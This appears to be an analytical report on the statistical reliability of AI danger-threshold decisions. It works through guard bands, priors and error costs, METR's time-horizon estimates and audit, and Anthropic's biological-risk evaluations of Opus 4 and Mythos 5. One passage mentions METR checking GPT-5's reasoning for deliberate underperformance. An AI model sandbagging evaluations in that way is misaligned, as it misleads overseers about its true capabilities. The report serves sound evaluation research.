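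The company now misses a model with a true rate of 52% about 2% of the time, down from 31%. But it also wrongly flags a model with a true rate of 40%, ten points below the cut, about 38% of the time, up from 3%. At a true rate of 45%, it raises a false alarm about 75% of the time. The false alarm rate falls below 10% only when the model's true rate is about 35% or lower.

These figures assume 100 independent tasks. If the tasks are 25 problems in four versions each, a model exactly at the cut scores at or below the line of 41 about 21% of the time. To bring that back under 5%, the company would have to lower the line to 28 tasks, or seven problems. It would then flag a model with a true rate of 40% about 85% of the time, so the test would rarely clear a model near the threshold. With 400 independent tasks, the line would be at 183, and the company would flag the 40% model less than 1% of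 the time.

Manufacturers also face decisions close to a cut score. They often approve a part using an index called Cpk, which measures how comfortably a production process stays within its tolerances, and they typically require a value of at least 1.33. They estimate the index from perhaps 20 to 50 measurements. In *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove that if the true index is exactly 1.33, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows. As with a longer exam, extra measurements only narrow the zone in which the decision is unstable, and halving that zone takes four times as many measurements.

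To see how many real decisions fall in that zone, Jiang and Yang took 880 part dimensions with 32 measurements each and redrew the measurements at random 5,000 times. Most approvals rarely changed, but for 7.84% of the dimensions, the less common decision came up in more than a fifth of the redraws. They suggest requiring a score of 1.621 instead of 1.33, which would cut the approval rate for a process exactly at 1.33 to about 5%. They put the margin above the cut score because in a factory, as in a licensing exam, the harmful mistake is a score that is too high.

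The factory figure probably understates the problem for AI. Most of the 880 dimensions were far from the limit, but successive AI models tend to approach a threshold, so one will eventually be close to it.

### What the preceding model adds

The calculations so far start from a known true rate, but a developer knows only the score. An exam board can use its other candidates' results to estimate how likely each true rate is. Huynh (1980), in *Statistical Inference for False Positive and False Negative Error Rates*, gives formulas for the precision of the resulting error-rate estimates, and these formulas work with as few as 25 candidates if the exam is reliable enough. A developer with only one model has to supply a prior, a statement of how likely each true rate was before the test.

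Suppose the new model solves 45 of the 100 tasks. Bowyer and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats every true success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test. With that prior and this result, the probability that the model's true rate is above 50% is 16%.

The company also has test results from the preceding model. Suppose that model's true rate was 40%. If the new model is a light update, the company might expect about 40% again, give or take seven points. This expectation carries as much weight as 50 imaginary tasks, of which the model solved 20. Adding the real results gives 65 successes and 85 failures, and the probability that the model is above the cut drops to 5%. But if the new model comes from a much larger training run, the company might expect 60%, again give or take seven points, which is equivalent to 30 imaginary successes and 20 failures. The totals are then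 75 successes and 75 failures, and the probability is 50%.

| Expectation before the test | Probability of being above, 100 independent tasks | Probability of being above, effective sample size 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None (flat prior) | 16% | 31% |
| Same as the preceding model, about 40% | 5% | 7% |
| A leap to about 60% | 50% | 81% |

Every row has the same score. The prior expectation matters even more when the tasks are similar, and two reasonable people could see a score of 45 out of 100 and arrive at probabilities of 7% and 81%.

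Bowyer and colleagues prefer flat priors, so that the benchmark alone determines the error bars. They argue that an informative prior can make the estimate more precise if it is correct, but that in practice nobody knows the correct one, and an arbitrary choice introduces bias. A flat prior is sensible for a published score but less obviously right for a safety decision, because it is also an assumption, and a strange one for a company whose previous model has just reached 40%. If the company uses an informative prior instead, its wish to release the model gives it an incentive to choose one that assumes little progress. Writing the prior down before the test, and also showing the result under a more pessimistic one, would limit this bias.

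Miller recommends giving both models the same tasks when comparing them, because the chance difficulty of the tasks affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. But if the 100 tasks happen to be unusually hard, both scores are too low. The company would then know quite precisely that the new model is five points better than the old one, but not whether five points was enough to cross the threshold. Miller writes that a model's score usually has no inherent meaning on its own and makes sense mainly in relation to other models' scores, yet a cut score requires interpreting one model's score on its own.

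### What each error costs

Given a probability that the model is above the threshold, how high does it have to be before the company acts? Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose whichever option has the lowest expected cost. Let P be the probability that the model is above. Placing it below costs P × C(miss) on average, and placing it above costs (1 − P) × C(false alarm). The company should therefore place it above when

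P × C(miss) > (1 − P) × C(false alarm)

Collecting the terms in P on one side gives the rule in the form that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) uses:

P > C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the company acts when the probability that the model is above the danger threshold reaches 50%. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it acts at about 1%.

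The next table applies the rule to the constructed test, using a flat prior. The last two columns give the highest number of solved tasks at which the company should still place the model below the threshold.

| Cost of a missed danger, in false alarms | Treat as above when the probability exceeds | Highest score for "below", 100 independent tasks | Highest score for "below", 25 problems in four versions |
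|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 45 | 40 |
| 10 | 9% | 43 | 36 |
| 20 | 5% | 41 | 32 |
| 100 | 1% | 38 | 24 |

If the tasks are independent, the earlier guard band, with its line at 41, is right for a company that considers a missed danger between 17 and 26 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that picks "5%" because it is the conventional figure makes that judgement without noticing. If it thinks a missed danger is closer to 100 times as bad, its margin is too small.

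A developer could decide how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm without directly valuing the harm of a biological attack. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) shows how to do this for a milder problem in medicine, by inferring the ratio from the probability at which someone would act. If a man would have a biopsy when his risk of prostate cancer is 20% or more, but not when it is lower, he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A developer could likewise state the probability of danger at which it would switch on its safeguards, which would commit it to a ratio that outsiders could dispute.

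Kaur also applies the rule to tests that count harmful outputs and find none. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay needs a result that shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1% then takes 915 independent prompts without a single harmful output. If both rates are a tenth as high, it takes 9,204. Many published safety benchmarks have a few hundred prompts.

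The rule simplifies the real decision in two ways. It treats every missed danger as equally harmful, although overlooking a model at 51% is probably much less harmful than overlooking one at 90%, a mistake the test rarely makes. It also assumes a single response to a model above the threshold, when a developer usually has several. An extra filter is a small burden, so a probability of a few percent may justify it, while a halt to development is a much larger burden and needs a higher probability. A score of 45 out of 100 could therefore justify the filter but not the halt.

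## METR's time horizons for single models and for the trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR has since published horizons for many leading models, and its chart showing the horizon doubling every few months is one of the most widely cited in AI. A developer could use the horizon as a cut score, for example by requiring stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least eight hours. METR publishes a margin of error with each figure, which can be used to estimate how reliable such a decision would be.

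### How METR computes a time horizon

For most of its 2026 measurements, METR used 228 tasks grouped into 79 families of similar tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can mark. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as a task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

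Each AI model attempts every task several times, typically eight, and either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

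horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. This implies a slope of roughly 0.6 for the curve relating success rate to task length, and predicted success rates of 56% on eight-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. Because the curve is so flat, an error of ten percentage points in the success rate near the middle of the curve, which is typical for 25 independent tasks, doubles or halves the horizon.

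Tasks in the same family resemble one another, which reduces the effective sample size. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so that 16 similar tasks together count as much as four unrelated ones. It computes a confidence interval with a bootstrap. It draws families at random from its suite, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It fits the curve to the redrawn data, repeats this many times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

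A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's chance on any one task can be far from even. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the model always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts at the same tasks would therefore do little to narrow the interval.

### Why the intervals widen upward

METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A main author on the original paper wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR tested in March 2026 had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and the website Tokenfeed reports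 its interval as 8.5 to 55 hours.

Earlier models had much narrower intervals, usually about a factor of two in each direction. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. The suite has plenty of tasks that are too hard for weak models but few that are too hard for strong ones, since only 31 of the 228 take eight hours or more and none takes more than 30 hours. If a bootstrap draw leaves out most of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, the fitted curve declines only slightly over the task lengths in the suite and reaches 50% at a length METR never tested. The lower end of the interval is better supported, because the model's successes on the many shorter tasks rule out a very short horizon.

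Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The upper bound fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks.

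When METR added Mythos Preview to its public page in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. A suite with too few tasks that are hard for a model can still show that the model is above a low threshold, but it can't rule out that the model is above a high one.

### Placing these models at 8 and 40 hours

The thresholds of 8 and 40 hours, a working day and a working week, are hypothetical and chosen for convenience. Treating the bootstrap results as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with different widths above and below the estimate, can turn an interval into a probability. In METR's first interval for Opus 4.5, the upper bound is 4.2 times the estimate, or 1.96 standard deviations above it, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 2.1. Eight hours is 1.66 times the estimate, or 0.69 standard deviations above it, so about a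 quarter of the curve lies above 8 hours.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Chance of being above 8 hours | Chance of being above 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, first estimate | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 25% | Under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, larger suite | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 17% | Under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 83% | 8% |
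| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | At least 16 h (taken as 16) | 8.5 to 55 h | 98% | 7% |

If the threshold had been eight hours, a developer relying on the first estimate would have placed Opus 4.5 below it, with about a one in four chance of being wrong. Under the expected-cost rule, that risk is acceptable only if a missed danger is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm. If the threshold had been 40 hours, the same estimate would have been enough for almost any developer to place the model below it, despite the estimate's very wide interval.

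The bootstrap describes only how the estimate would vary if METR drew a different set of tasks. These percentages come from treating it as a probability distribution for the model's true horizon, which amounts to assuming that, before the test, a horizon between one and two hours was as likely as one between 10 and 20 hours. METR had reason to think otherwise. It said at the time that it would be surprised if Opus 4.5 had a horizon above 20 hours, partly because its staff had worked with the model.

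The last column is especially doubtful for the two strongest models, because 40 hours is longer than any task in the suite. Opus 4.6 has a slightly higher chance than Mythos Preview of being above 40 hours only because its interval is wider, so the difference isn't evidence that it is more capable.

METR has used more than the horizon to assess a single model. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) describes its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 for the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and asked OpenAI to answer a checklist about whether the measured capabilities could be misleading. Relying on the horizon alone would have been risky, because METR's first estimate for GPT-5, about 2 hours 18 minutes, rose by 55% to 3 hours 34 minutes with the larger suite. The upper end of the interval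 rose from 4 hours 41 minutes to 8 hours.

### What METR found when it audited its own method

In March 2026, METR published an audit of how much its time-horizon results depend on analysis choices. Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon at the time, so its estimate was the most sensitive to those choices.

The audit followed the discovery of a mistake in METR's software. Regularization, a penalty on extreme parameter values, had made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from the roughly 14.5 hours METR first reported to about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

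The shape of the curve mattered even more. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A model could therefore drop below a cut score because it got better at short tasks.

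METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. To compare them, it left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the results on that family. The method that predicted best uses the same slope for all models. METR's published adjustments imply that this method gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

Next, METR removed the 34 public tasks, since a model might have seen them in training. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine learning tasks in RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimisation problems, and METR sees the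 result as an example of how much a few tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon.

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR found that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated them, so the horizons of the strongest models are probably too long. METR estimated the effect by adding increasing amounts of artificial noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to lengths with no noise at all. This shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third, although METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

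| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First published figure, before the correction | About 14.5 h |
| Corrected | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | About 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | About 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

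METR correctly stresses that nearly all of these figures lie within the original interval, but that does little to help someone who has to place the model above or below a threshold. With an eight-hour threshold, Opus 4.6 would be above it in four of these analyses and below it in the other three, although all seven use the same attempts. A developer that chose its method after seeing the results could have justified either decision.

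Most of METR's alternatives lower the horizons of the strongest models, which suggests that the published figures lean toward false alarms. But the audit left out at least one correction that raises horizons. METR counts only successful human attempts, yet if a person gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. An increase of that size would lift Opus 4.6's horizon on the private tasks from 7 hours 11 minutes back above eight hours.

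The software used to run the test also affects a model's measured time horizon. When METR moved to a new system in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Some of this is chance, but o3 did significantly worse under the new system, perhaps because the old one elicited its abilities slightly better.

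### Why the trend survives errors that reverse a placement

A forecaster who wants to know when AI models will reach a certain horizon can use a simple formula:

time until crossing = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

Using the larger suite, METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, going from Opus 4.5's estimated horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes to a threshold of 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings, or about 380 days. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was twice the estimate, models will cross the threshold 131 days earlier, and if it was half the estimate, 131 days later. A forecaster can tolerate an error of about four months. But if the threshold is eight hours and the true horizon is 10 hours 40 minutes, a developer relying on the estimate has placed the model below the threshold when it is above it.

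The slope of the trend is more robust still. An error that doubles every model's horizon, for example because METR hired slow programmers, raises the whole line without making it steeper. Errors that affect only one model partly cancel out over a dozen or more models. The horizons also span about 14 doublings, from perhaps three seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 12 hours, so a twofold error at one end changes that count by only one.

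ErnestScribbler confirmed this in a reanalysis that carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people would multiply or divide the horizons themselves by 2.3.

METR designed the measure to track the long-run trend, not to place individual models. The same author who couldn't choose between 3.5 and 6.5 hours wrote for METR that the most important numbers were the slope of that trend and its extrapolation, "not the exact time horizon of any particular model". His team did only the work needed to establish a solid trend, because writing tasks and timing people on them is very expensive. He adds that comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than either model's horizon, but it still makes little sense to care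 whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

The trend can still help in judging a single model, though, because it provides a prior expectation to weigh against the test score. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon should have grown from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 8 hours over that period, but METR measured 12 hours. Someone who trusted the trend would have suspected that this measurement was somewhat too high, and several of METR's alternative analyses support that suspicion. But a prior based on the trend would also lead to underestimating a model whose capabilities really had jumped, which is the kind of model a developer most needs to detect.

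In January 2026, Cotra used the trend to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a median guess of 24 hours. After METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software much too conservative, although she didn't take that figure literally.

### How the trend itself could be wrong

Critics of the chart reasonably argue that even the slope is less certain than it looks, because the doubling time depends heavily on the start date of the trend line. With METR's larger suite, it is 196 days for models since 2019 (using older estimates for the first few), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, going from 5 hours 20 minutes to 40 hours would take anywhere from about 8 to 19 months, a wider spread than a twofold error in the starting horizon would cause.

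Changing the task suite also changes the slope of the trend. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it considers a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection rules.

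Errors that grow with task length are the most serious threat to the trend, because they change the slope of the line rather than moving the whole line up or down. If a tenfold increase in METR's measured lengths were really only eightfold, the true doubling time would be about 11% longer. METR has human times for few of its longest tasks, and one of its researchers, Tom Cunningham, notes that a consistent bias in the estimates could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. This can't be checked with the public data.

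The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that every doubling in the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. They let the data determine the relationship by estimating the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI models. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but part of that growth took place in a range where a longer horizon meant little extra ability. A margin of a factor of two below the threshold would likewise provide much less safety at 20 minutes than at 10 hours.

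Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the chart doesn't describe real work. He compares projections of METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's figure grew more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. The exact ratios don't mean much, because he uses horizons inferred from another index of AI capability rather than measured by METR. But METR agrees that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work, and found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. A developer whose threshold concerns real research or real attacks would need to know the ratio between horizons on METR's tasks and horizons on that work, and an error in that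 ratio could easily be larger than everything in METR's audit.

### Harder tasks in November 2026

METR dealt with the shortage of hard tasks by adding much longer ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

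Longer tasks should narrow the intervals for the strongest models, but some models will still be too close to a threshold to place above or below it. Even if the error shrank back to a factor of two in each direction, a 40-hour threshold would lie inside the interval of any model measured between 20 and 80 hours. If time horizons doubled every 131 days, the leading models would take almost nine months to pass through that range.

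The new suite also includes tasks that a program can't mark, and Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him. Developers train models heavily on tasks that can be marked automatically, so a horizon measured on such tasks probably overstates how well a model would choose a research direction. If a danger threshold depends on that kind of judgement, a long horizon could wrongly suggest that a model has crossed it.

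## Anthropic's biological weapons thresholds, from Claude Opus 4 to Mythos 5

METR can run a model on hundreds of tasks, but those tasks only indirectly reflect the harm that most danger thresholds describe. Some of Anthropic's biological tests reflect it much more directly because they measure how much a model helps actual people, but each test involves only a handful of them. Anthropic relied on such tests for two well-documented decisions, about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

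### The trial behind the Opus 4 decision

In 2025, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It required the third, ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. ASL-3 meant filters against dangerous exchanges and tighter security for the model's weights.

Anthropic ran a trial to find out whether Opus 4 had reached that threshold, and described it in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

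The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. A third group, with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's and got ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. According to its threat analysis, a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

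Opus 4's 2.53 was therefore on the acceptable side of the lower figure, 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger.

The trial could not have produced the upper figure, a ratio of 5. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone in the other group would have given a ratio of only 4. The trial could therefore help show that a model was safe, but it could not have shown that a model was dangerous by Anthropic's standard.

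### How far a repeat could move the ratio

Suppose Anthropic had run the same trial again with new participants. The ratio would have come out above 2.8 if the Opus 4 group's average was more than 2.8 times the control group's. The calculation is simplest with the difference between those two quantities:

D = model group's average − 2.8 × control group's average

For Opus 4, D was 63 − 2.8 × 25, or −7 points. Its standard error is

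standard error of D = √(SE(model group)² + 2.8² × SE(control group)²)

where SE is the standard error of each group's average. Anthropic doesn't define its "±" figures where it reports these results. If they are standard deviations across participants and each group had nine people, each average has a standard error of 13 ÷ √9, or 4.3 points, and D has a standard error of 12.9. The result was then only about half a standard error below the line. If the true averages were exactly 63% and 25%, a repeat would land above 2.8 about 29% of the time. The first trial's averages contain random error too, and allowing for it raises the chance to about 35%.

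The "±" could also mean a 95% confidence interval or a standard error:

| Meaning of "±" | 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio | Chance that a repeat puts Opus 4 above 2.8 | Chance that a repeat puts Sonnet 4 above 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across participants | 1.8 to 3.9 | 35% | 6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.6 to 5.4 | 40% | 15% |
| Standard error | 1.0 to no upper limit | 45% | 30% |

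The standard error of 13 points in the last row is very unlikely. With nine people, it implies a standard deviation of 39 points, and the largest possible value for scores averaging 25% is about 43. To produce that spread, about a quarter of the control group would have had to write nearly perfect plans while the rest scored close to zero, but Anthropic reports that every participant made critical errors. The chance that a repeat would have put Opus 4 on the other side of 2.8 was therefore probably between 35% and 40%.

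Most of this uncertainty comes from the control group, who did not use the model. The formula multiplies that group's error by 2.8, which makes it the source of almost nine tenths of the variance of D. If one member of a nine-person control group had scored 23 points lower, Opus 4's ratio would have been 2.8. Tripling the control group would cut the standard error of D from 12.9 to 8.2, while tripling the Opus 4 group would cut it only to 12.4. Even if the true averages were exactly those observed, Anthropic would have needed about 80 people in each group for a repeat of the trial to have only a 5% chance of giving a ratio above 2.8.

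Anthropic in effect used a guard band, although it didn't say how wide. To clear a model with a true ratio of exactly 2.8 at most 5% of the time, it would have had to clear only models with an observed ratio below about 2.1, if the "±" figures are standard deviations. Opus 4 falls inside the resulting band, between about 2.1 and 2.8, and Sonnet 4 falls below it, which matches Anthropic's placements.

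Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stricter safeguards, so an error in its trial could only have caused a false alarm. Anthropic could have missed a danger only with Sonnet 4, which it placed below the threshold. Sonnet 4's ratio was well under 2.8, but Anthropic had tested an earlier version that was probably less capable than the released one. The company planned further testing and didn't expect it to change the decision.

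These calculations cover only random error. The participants wrote plans, and Anthropic calls such trials much weaker proxies than real-world scenarios, where people also need materials, persistence and laboratory skill. Anthropic was unsure how a ratio measured in a trial translates into real risk.

### Why Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4

The other tests gave conflicting results. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 50% would rule the danger out and a score above 80% would count as evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on only 17, one fewer than two older models and far short of Anthropic's cut score of 27. The binomial standard error on 17 out of 33 is about three questions, so random error is unlikely to explain a gap of ten,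 though Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. The previous model had already beaten the experts' average on a multiple-choice virology test, so that test could no longer rule the danger out.

Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the two virology tasks. Both scores fell between the two thresholds, where Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 partly because biosecurity specialists who questioned both models found it clearly weaker than Opus 4. They also found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

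Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes Anthropic calling its use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional", and asks whether the company's tests supported the decision. The tests didn't show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but they did support Anthropic's weaker finding that the danger couldn't be ruled out, since a trial with a one in three chance of reversing on a repeat can't rule it out. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* described the launch as the first real test of the company's 2023 pledge to hold back certain models until it had adequate safety measures.

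OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In July 2025, it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on its own virtual computer, and treated it as High capability for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was activating the safeguards as a precaution. *AI and biological risk*, a forecast of when AI will reach such thresholds, treats OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's novice threshold as roughly equivalent. Both companies acted because they could not rule out that their model had crossed the threshold. Their decisions can't be used to check the tests' accuracy, because neither company established which side of the threshold its model was on.

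### Mythos 5 and the two weapons thresholds

By 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and people with basic technical training, much like the threshold for Opus 4. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a novel weapon using the model in place of one of the world's perhaps few hundred leading specialists.

In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5 was for a small number of vetted partners, and Fable 5, which had extra filters, was for everyone. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models.

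The automated tests for CB-1 again gave mixed results. Mythos 5 scored 77% and 91% on the two virology tasks, where Anthropic now considered any score over 80% notable. It scored 56% on the multiple-choice test, where experts averaged 22%. On another test, it scored below the lower of two levels of concern. Two earlier models had done slightly better than the 77%. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders gave credit for, and didn't believe the model was less capable.

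None of this had much influence on the CB-1 placement, because Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof. Given its earlier models and Mythos 5's general strength, it would have placed the model at CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence not to.

For CB-2, Anthropic still treated the model as below the threshold unless evidence showed that it had crossed. The strongest evidence of a crossing came from a harmless exercise in which six teams spent 16 hours designing a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an expert in using language models, and Mythos 5. Three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than every team with one, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

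Six teams are too few to establish Anthropic's conclusion that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If all the teams had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The result therefore fits Anthropic's conclusion, but it also fits a moderate advantage for the specialists and some bad luck. Every team had the model, so the exercise also doesn't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

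Other evidence also suggested that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. On a task that involved designing biological sequences from limited data, it predicted the sequences' properties better than 90% of the 57 people who had attempted the task. Experts who probed the model for dangerous abilities called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

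Anthropic cited two weaknesses as evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold. The model was good at recombining published knowledge but seldom had ideas that reviewers considered new. It also had poor judgement and would carry out plans even after noticing flaws in them. In a trial where five three-person teams planned a catastrophic scenario with the model's help, every plan had critical gaps.

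Five failures out of five don't rule out a substantial success rate. If 45% of such teams could produce a workable plan, five teams in a row would still fail about 5% of the time. Anthropic also expected that better prompting and software could fix some of the model's faults, such as inventing citations and forgetting constraints in long sessions. If so, some of the faults the testers saw came from weak elicitation, and a determined team might get more out of the model than they did.

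An outside assessment of the next version, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably didn't cross CB-2, but objects that the finding depends mainly on the subjective judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts and that no third party checked it. It also estimates that the people who attempted the sequence task had two to ten times as many resources as the model. Mythos 5 had the same limit of a million tokens, the units of text a model processes, so its score may also be too low.

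### The new wording of CB-2

Two weeks before the Mythos 5 decision, Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold. The threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors make and use novel weapons. From 26 May 2026, a model had to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise to meet it. The change drew wider attention in August, when *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a Next Web article about the company's new Risk Report, covered it.

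Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy changelog that it had revised the threshold to track the danger better. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, excerpted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the company called the change a clarification and argued that its reasons for placing past models below the old threshold also applied to the new one.

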